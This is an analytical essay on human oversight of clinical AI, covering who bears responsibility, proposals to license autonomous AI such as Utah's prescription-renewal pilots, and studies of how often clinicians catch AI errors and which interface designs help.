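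There is also limited evidence that spending the money would make patients safer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 scoping review that identified 77 organisational frameworks for AI in health care and found that many had limited real-world applicability. They conclude that the evidence for governance processes reducing patient harm "remains limited". The case that the four conditions are necessary is stronger than the case that they are sufficient. A clinician can't check an output without time to look at it, but may still miss an error when all four conditions are met.

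### Shared responsibility and poor products

Spreading responsibility across an organisation could leave nobody responsible. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for unclear or poorly implemented responsibilities in the design, procurement, validation, deployment, monitoring and correction of clinical AI. The term does not mean that no law applies. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes how such a gap can arise when each party assumes another will catch the error. According to Abdelqader and colleagues, the clinician on the ward remains exposed to legal liability that the manufacturer often disclaims.

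The usual reply is to divide the work explicitly. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that responsibility should be "shared but not diluted". It assigns training data quality, software design and update safety to developers; procurement, staffing, local validation and monitoring to hospitals; and interpretation and the final care plan to clinicians. Patients contribute their values and preferences but should not have to detect defects. In October 2026, the American Medical Association published its own framework for dividing responsibility (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

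Hospitals need to assign oversight to specific people who can be reached, not just to categories of people. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that an institution should specify who reviews an AI-mediated decision, when they review it, what information they have, whether they can reverse it, and how they document the review. Patients should also be able to find out who is answerable and ask that person to reconsider. Working out these details for each tool helps a hospital find gaps in oversight before they harm anyone.

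The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They say that AI cannot take over weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome. Many patients also seem to want a doctor in charge. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary.

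This is compatible with most of the hospital view. The endocrinologist can remain accountable for deciding on a biopsy, while the hospital is accountable for putting the tool in her clinic. The division is less clear when she accepts a false alarm, because the harm then comes from both her judgment and the hospital's choice of tool.

Developers might also come to rely on a well-organised hospital to make up for the faults in their products. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, says that clinician review has become a "crutch" that lets manufacturers move risk out of their products and onto users. Article 26 offers some protection because the duties it places on hospitals do not replace the developer's. A hospital that records how long staff spend correcting a tool also has evidence to use when the tool's contract comes up for renewal. That evidence is less useful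 if the tool came with the hospital's health record software and there are few alternatives.

### What the hospital still needs from the developer

Most of what advocates of hospital-based oversight want is compatible with building oversight into the product. Each of the four conditions requires something from both the hospital and the product.

| Condition | What the developer can supply | What the hospital has to supply |
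|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training data, intended use and known failures | Tests on its own patients, and staff training |
| Time | Short, readable outputs and fewer needless alerts | Working hours for review |
| Authority | A reject option as easy to use as the accept option | A written policy on who may override, and support for those who do |
| Ability to intervene | Stop controls, and a view of past and planned actions | Someone available to act, and a safe way to work without the tool |

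The two views are harder to reconcile on whether a product can be reviewable regardless of where it is used. For its fourth criterion, on independent review, the FDA looks at the software, its labelling and its intended use. If van de Sande and colleagues are right, whether a product is reviewable also depends on the hospital, yet the developer qualifies for the same exemption wherever it sells the software.

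## The case for ending mandatory human review of some tasks

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than clinicians at a task, a clinician who corrects it makes the results worse. For such tasks, they dispute the assumption that a well-made check improves care, which supporters of oversight share whether they look to the developer or to the hospital. More time and a clearer screen might help the reviewer, but the reviewer has less to fix as the AI improves.

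### Five cognitive tasks

The essay covers five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It claims that generative AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at all five, and predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Physical procedures such as surgery and childbirth would stay with people. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

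These limits leave out much of the AI that hospitals use today. An ambient scribe does none of the five tasks, and tools that read scans fall under the radiology exception. The argument applies more directly to a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a visit, or to an agent that orders tests and adjusts medicines.

Most of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors comes from simulated consultations and written cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several of the studies. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On 56 difficult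 cases, a Microsoft system succeeded about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few hospital doctors ever do.

The claim that a reviewer makes results worse rests on different studies. The most important is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that compared people, AI and the two together. Pairing improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. The paper offers two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, in which people, especially experts, tend to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The other is deskilling, in which doctors who rely on AI get worse at the task themselves. Researchers have observed this in endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

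Two of the authors would profit if hospitals and regulators accepted the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The physician Vinay Prasad replies that much of what JAMA publishes comes from people who profit from what they recommend, and says he would welcome a rebuttal by someone without a conflict. He also thinks it is entirely possible that doctors would worsen outcomes by overriding AI. The authors' financial interests are a good reason to check which studies they chose, but don't affect the logic of their argument.

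### When a reviewer helps

Emanuel put the reasoning simply in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it has very few mistakes to find and a great many correct answers to spoil. A simple inequality makes this precise. Review helps only if

e · d · B > (1 − e) · f · H

where

- e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong;
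- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right;
- f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes;
- B is the benefit of catching an error;
- H is the harm of a wrong change.

The left side is the average benefit of review per output, and the right side is the average harm. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs, and that each catch does as much good as each wrong change does harm. These figures are invented, and real ones vary with the task and the reviewer. For 1,000 outputs, they give the following results.

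| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 50 | 5 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 45 | About 50 |
| Errors after review | 95 | About 55 |

The same reviewer slightly improves the weaker system but makes the better system's error rate more than five times as high. If a system has a 1% error rate and the reviewer still catches half the errors, review reduces errors overall only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than about 0.5% of correct outputs.

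The inequality does not include the clinician's unaided accuracy. A doctor who would diagnose fewer patients correctly than the AI can still be a useful reviewer if she notices some of its errors and leaves its other answers alone. The AI's greater accuracy therefore doesn't by itself imply that doctors make its results worse. That conclusion also requires doctors to be bad at telling which answers are wrong, which the paper's evidence on algorithm aversion is meant to show.

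The sizes of B and H matter just as much. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer in the illustration does as much good as harm if the benefit of a catch is about ten times the harm of a wrong change. That ratio is plausible for sepsis, because the patient may die if the AI misses it, whereas a doctor who wrongly suspects it may only order an unnecessary blood test. The ratio is much less plausible when both mistakes are serious, as in a choice between two strong drugs. A hospital could therefore reasonably keep mandatory review for one decision and drop it for another, even if the AI was equally accurate at both.

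### AI alone, clinicians alone, and both together

Few studies compare all three arrangements on the same cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists recent studies in a table, including three randomized studies that made this comparison.

| Study | Task and participants | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
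| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning on six written cases; 50 physicians; GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Treatment and management decisions on five written cases; 92 physicians; GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Correct diagnosis among the top ten suggestions, 302 published cases; 20 physicians; a version of Google's PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

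AI alone had the highest score in all three studies. Supporters of the argument tend to cite the 2024 trial, which found a 16-point gap between AI alone and physicians with AI, but it used only six cases. In the later trial by the same group, the gap nearly disappeared. McDuff and colleagues used many more cases and found a gap of about seven points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect with models of that generation.

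These studies also tested something slightly different from review. In the two GPT-4 trials, physicians could consult the AI while working out their own answers, rather than being asked to approve or change a finished AI decision, so the trials don't measure d or f. Inexperience may also explain part of the gap. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies of this kind had never used advanced generative AI.

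Broader evidence is more favourable to human-AI teams than the 2024 meta-analysis. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, especially that of junior clinicians, but that teams rarely got the full benefit of combining the two. Medical Economics reports the paper's conclusion that teams did not outperform AI alone. If a team only matches AI alone, review wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't hurt patients. That would be a good reason to end review where clinicians are scarce, but it is a weaker claim than the one in JAMA.

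Some studies have found that physicians' input makes AI diagnoses more accurate. A 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, described in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, used more than 2,000 written cases and 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. The researchers combined these lists with language models' answers and found that mixed groups of physicians and models were the most accurate. People and models probably make different mistakes, so pooling their answers cancels some of them out. But pooling is a statistical procedure in which nobody has a veto. The result shows that clinicians know things the models don't, but not that a single tired doctor can apply that knowledge to the right cases. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* covers a Lancet Digital Health study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases, though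 the number of cases was limited.

Most newer studies don't test physicians working with AI. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 model 76 real emergency department cases. It reached the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of them, against 55.3% for physicians. This supports the premise that AI can outperform physicians, but the study did not test physicians using the model, so it provides little evidence of how a reviewer would affect the model's accuracy. OpenAI has since replaced o1. The JAMA article cites this kind of turnover to dismiss an unfavourable meta-analysis of 83 studies, 80 of which used older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates points out, most of the models in the article's own favourable evidence are also out of date.

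### Written cases and real patients

In a written case, a clinician has already questioned the patient, picked out the relevant facts and left out the confusing ones. A doctor reviewing the AI's answer sees only the same text, so she can't draw on other knowledge of the patient, which is one of the best reasons for having her review it. On a ward, for example, she might know that the medicine list in the chart is wrong. Studies of written cases may therefore understate how many errors a reviewer would catch in practice. They may also understate how many errors the AI would make, because it has not had to gather the facts itself.

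In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician says hospitals spent decades measuring processes, such as whether staff followed a guideline, and learned that doing better on them does not always make patients healthier. He thinks research on AI is repeating the mistake. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where decision support built on a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

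The trial is good evidence for Ranji's general warning. It is weaker evidence on the dispute over review, because it tested AI only as an assistant to clinicians. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians may have ignored good advice. Settling the dispute would require a trial that compared AI alone with clinicians alone and with clinicians using AI, and that followed patients long enough to see who got better.

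One study cited in the JAMA paper, a 2023 randomized trial, does involve real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a clear numerical target, and regular blood sugar readings soon show when a dose is wrong. Tasks like this seem much better candidates for ending review than open-ended diagnosis, where a mistake can go unnoticed for months.

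For broader advice, the AI's error rate may still be too high for the argument to work. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a 2025 study that tested 31 language models on 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The models' recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but at a rate near that, even a mediocre reviewer would be worth having.

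Emanuel accepts that too few studies have taken place in real clinical settings. He blames this on a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment, which makes it hard to run AI without a supervising clinician even as an experiment. His argument has some merit, because the evidence from real patients needed before AI is allowed to work alone can only be collected by letting it work alone somewhere. The practical proposals therefore start with supervision and remove it in stages.

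### Licensing AI like a clinician

The most detailed proposal is *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel, which JAMA published in April. It concerns autonomous AI agents. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed Bergman about how the scheme would work, using the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors:

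1. The AI takes the three-step US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams, and has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It then works under supervision at the clinic, much as a newly qualified doctor does in residency, while clinicians review its cases.
3. If it performs adequately over a set number of patients, it receives a licence for a defined range of work in that setting. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician.
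4. The licence lasts one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the scheme. Hospitals would still have to test the AI on their own patients and report harm.

Exams are the weakest part of this. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that a system with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may still reason poorly when new and conflicting information appears, and that safety scores correlate only moderately with medical knowledge scores. So most of the assurance would have to come from the supervised period. The clinic could also measure d and f directly during that period if it recorded each change its reviewers made and what happened to the patient afterwards.

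Wachter evidently doesn't need to accept Emanuel's claim about reviewers to support licensing. The August essay singles out his view that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care while AI alone becomes medicine's "economy class". Bergman argues that helping existing doctors work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of them, whereas AI that works alone can. For the rural health centre, as for tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, AI alone may be worth having even if it is somewhat worse than a good doctor. This argument is more secure than the one about reviewers, but it applies to fewer places, and a well-staffed teaching hospital isn't one of them.

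Other proposals would move faster, or act through the states. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would let AI prescribe medicines without human sign-off, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). Two advocacy groups have written model bills for state legislatures. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license AI separately for informational and autonomous roles, with risk tiers based on the patient's condition. It also declares that states must not use regulation to protect human clinicians' incomes. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous AI a new class of health care provider. Bergman would prefer that states leave the testing of clinical competence to the federal government and concentrate on matters such as supervision and enforcement.

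### Monitoring, and the Utah pilots

Once an AI has a licence, a human on the loop would replace the reviewer. The AI would handle routine cases and pass unusual ones to a clinician. The inequality shows why this is attractive. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and flags 50 uncertain cases that contain 8 of them. The reviewer from the earlier illustration would catch 4 errors among the flagged cases and spoil about 2 correct answers. Among the other 950, she would catch 1 error and spoil about 47 correct answers. Reviewing only the flagged cases would correct more errors than it introduced, and would take a twentieth of the time.

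All of this depends on the AI flagging the right cases. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare the human on the loop to a school principal who doesn't know there is a problem until a student turns up at the office. They warn that AI is much worse at expressing uncertainty than at passing medical exams, and that companies may have little incentive to make it more cautious.

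Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI asks patients about their health, checks their prescription history and decides whether to renew a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can renew medicines in that class on its own. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

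TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the results the state has released for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

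These percentages mean that, of every 1,000 requests, doctors thought about 258 needed more than a routine renewal. The AI referred about 193 of those, or three-quarters, and would have renewed the other 65. That is a fairly high number of misses for a system whose safety depends on referral. But doctors aren't necessarily right to ask for more information, such as another blood test. Some of the 65 requests for information may have prevented harm, and others may have delayed a medicine the patient needed. The figures don't show which, because the state reported whether doctors agreed with the AI, not what happened to the patients.

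The threshold of 250 reviews is also low. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a widely used blood pressure medicine, that rate could mean serious errors for many patients.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. State officials answered that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. That review also means the published results don't show how the AI performs alone. Michelle Mello of Stanford University has warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after the state has accepted it, without the change getting the same scrutiny. Utah has already widened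 the experiment. By October it had pilots with Doctronic and three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### What doctors and patients would accept

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects this idea. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. A framework the AMA released the same week keeps doctors responsible for clinical judgment, human connection and the proper use of technology.

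The essay doesn't propose removing doctors from emergency departments, so Whyte's chest-pain example doesn't really answer it. His doubt about single tasks is more serious. A doctor who takes a history, chooses a test and explains the result can notice at any point that an earlier step went wrong. If AI does each step alone, that chance disappears, and studies that score the steps separately would not detect the loss. Like the Khoslas, the AMA has an interest in the outcome, since it represents the doctors whose work is in question.

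Patients mostly agree with the AMA on who should have the final say. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported in November on a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults. In the survey, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. For decisions about medicines, 49% were comfortable if a doctor could override the AI, and 11% if no doctor was involved. Doctors underestimated their patients' openness, since only 36% thought that most of their patients would accept AI decisions that a doctor could override.

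The public's openness to AI working without human review also varies by task. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, asked whether people were open to AI doing each of eight tasks alone, open to AI doing it with a final human review, or not open to AI doing it at all. For scheduling appointments, 29% were open to AI alone. The figure was 17% for ordering prescription refills, which is close to what Utah is testing, and 3% for making a diagnosis.

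These answers weigh heavily against using autonomous AI on patients who haven't agreed to it, but they don't show that patients want a doctor to approve every output. The 56% in the Gallup survey asked for a doctor who can overrule the AI, and a hospital could offer that by letting any patient ask a named clinician to reconsider. The Pew respondents who wanted a final review presumably expected the reviewer to catch mistakes. Some of them might change their minds if they learned that the reviewer introduced more errors than she corrected.

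## Whether clinicians catch AI errors, and what interface design adds

Researchers test whether clinicians notice an AI's mistakes by planting errors in its output and measuring the share that clinicians correct. This share is d in the inequality for when review helps. It has mostly been low, though it varies a good deal with the task and the clinician's experience.

### Planted errors in messages and diagnoses

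The experiment closest to everyday hospital use is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to answer 18 patient portal messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians on average left two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the problem, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

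No group answered the messages without AI, so the simulation can't show whether physicians would have made as many mistakes alone. The researchers counted an error as missed if it remained in the reply the physician sent, so the count may include errors that physicians noticed but thought too small to fix.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of software that checks clinical notes, reports that Biro's physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and false statements. Omissions may have been no harder to catch because a physician answering a message can compare the draft with the patient's question, whereas a physician checking a visit note has to remember the visit. With only four faulty drafts, the comparison is very rough.

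*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

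In the trial, the group with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians got about 62% of those cases right, which is a rough estimate of how often they resisted the bad advice. The rate was probably lower among physicians who had read the advice, since about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

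This result is better than the one for drafted messages, but the course may not explain it, because the trial had no untrained group. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can compare wrong advice only with right advice, not with no advice. On whether wrong advice is worse than none, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

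### Wrong suggestions on scans

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

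Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Each radiologist read mammograms with both right and wrong suggestions, so differences in skill between readers can't explain the drop. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, but that seems unlikely to account for the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists.

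Experience made more of a difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the marks. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it did not change. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that false alarms don't affect very experienced readers.

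Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because a missed cancer may go untreated. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites older research in which wrong prompts from computer-aided detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. It also cites an experiment by Gaube and others in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to follow advice, which would also affect a doctor who gets a bad second opinion from a colleague.

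One study suggests that clinicians can be more sceptical of AI than of each other. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because at the threshold the researchers had set, the AI raised more false alarms than a human first reader, and second readers did not correct enough of them to make up the difference.

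### What gets through in 1,000 notes

Estimating how many errors reach patients' charts requires both a catch rate and the error rate of a tool that hospitals use. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined three AI scribes already in use. They had AI models propose possible errors, set aside the unimportant ones, and told two other models to refute as many of the rest as they could. Clinicians then checked samples of the results. About one note in three contained an error that was not refuted. Some of these errors were invented identities or dates, which a patient record would normally have supplied. Excluding them lowers the rate to 24.8% of notes.

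That rate is plausible given what doctors report. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 current users said they found errors in 10–30% of their AI-generated documentation. They could report only the errors they had noticed.

Suppose 248 of 1,000 notes (24.8%) contain one error each. If clinicians catch a third of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, they correct about 83 notes and sign about 165 with the error still in them.

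Other evidence on notes is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a relative reduction of about 88%.

| For 1,000 notes | Catch rate from Biro's simulation (one-third) | Catch rate from speech-recognition notes (88%) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 248 | 248 |
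| Errors corrected | About 83 | About 218 |
| Notes signed with the error | About 165 | About 30 |

Neither catch rate comes from the scribes that Fox and colleagues examined, and the table assumes that reviewers add no errors. The lower rate is probably the better guide to ambient scribes, because speech recognition tends to produce a wrong word that makes the sentence read strangely, while a language model's mistakes usually read as well as the rest of the note. Not all of the 165 errors would matter much. In the UK survey, 52% of users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

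The number of errors that get past review also depends on how many are omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of errors in their own audit but 54–86% in others, and argue that different counting methods could explain the gap. A hospital choosing between safety features needs to know what share of its own scribe's errors are omissions, because a feature that exposes invented statements may not reveal missing information.

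### Explanations and source links

The case for building oversight into the product depends heavily on explanations, but experiments on them have been disappointing. In a 2023 JAMA study of written cases, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Highlighting part of a scan can show which area the model used, but the clinician still has to judge whether the model was right.

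Written explanations can be persuasive even when they are wrong. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

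This is a serious problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, on independent review. The FDA asks for more than a highlighted image, and a clinician who reads the underlying studies might do better than the participants in these experiments. But showing clinicians a reason does not ensure that they will reject a bad one. Explanations may be more useful to the people who test a tool before a hospital buys it, because those testers can compare many explanations and look for a recurring flaw like the pneumonia algorithm's.

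Linking each AI-written statement to the chart entry behind it makes the statement easier to check than an explanation does, because the clinician can see whether the statement and the entry match. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) supports such links but notes that clinicians seldom use them to verify a statement. Links can't help with omissions, since a missing fact has no sentence to attach a link to. The only complete remedy is to read the whole record, which takes the time the tool was supposed to save.

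Developers could instead have a second AI look for what the first one left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this on complete notes and on versions with one fact removed. The best of the simpler scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so a flag was almost no help in identifying which notes had omissions. Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the conversation and then checked the note for each of them. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones.

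The software catches omissions about as often as Biro's physicians did, and the two checks might complement each other. If their misses were independent, together they would catch about 58% of omissions. Their misses would probably overlap more than that, so the true figure would be lower. A list of possibly missing facts at least gives the clinician something specific to look for.

### Confidence signals

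The evidence for confidence signals is more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

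Wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier Pakistani trial. If the two trials were comparable, the signals would recover about half of that loss. But the later trial used a newer model, and the true benefit could be very small. It also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so a developer can't tell from it which one to build.

The traffic light was based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families, rather than on ChatGPT's own estimate of how sure it was. Other models may find a deliberate error quite easy to spot because they had no part in making it. They may be worse at spotting natural errors if models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could make physicians less careful than they would have been with no light. The next trial should therefore use errors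 that models actually make.

### Judging first and giving reasons

Asking clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer should, in principle, weaken automation bias. A radiologist who has written "benign" has to explain to herself why she is changing it. Older research on detection prompts supports this indirectly, since readers using the prompts missed cancers they had found without them. If the software had kept their first reading on the screen, they would have seen the conflict.

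The case for having doctors judge first rests on what went wrong, and none of the experiments above compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging afterwards. A doctor who must reach her own answer first also does the whole task herself, so the AI can improve the result but can't save her time. This may be acceptable for a mammogram, where a radiologist would look at the image anyway. It makes little sense for a drafted message, because a doctor who has written her own reply doesn't need the draft. She could instead open the draft only after noting the two or three points a reply must cover. This might help with omissions, but it also needs testing.

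There is even less evidence that requiring clinicians to give reasons helps them catch AI errors. In the first Pakistani trial, physicians in both groups had to give evidence for and against each diagnosis as part of the scoring, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. That gives some cause for doubt, although the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without this requirement. But a physician who has accepted a wrong diagnosis can often find something in the case to support it, particularly if the AI has already supplied the argument. Required reasons may be more useful to the hospital, which can read many of them together, than to the clinicians who write them.

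### An AI that waits for a physician

A more ambitious design withholds the AI's diagnosis and treatment advice from the patient until a physician has reviewed it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that works this way. One AI agent questions the patient by text, and another screens each reply for advice about the individual patient before it is sent. Afterwards the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews and edits both alongside the full transcript, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

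The researchers, most of whom work at Google, tested the system on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. For comparison, 20 less experienced physicians and 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants interviewed patients under the same restriction. The reviewers, 20 experienced primary care physicians, did not know whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Independent physicians rated the overall quality of the reviewed result favourably in 68.3% of the AI's cases, 35.0% of the less experienced physicians' cases and 43.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

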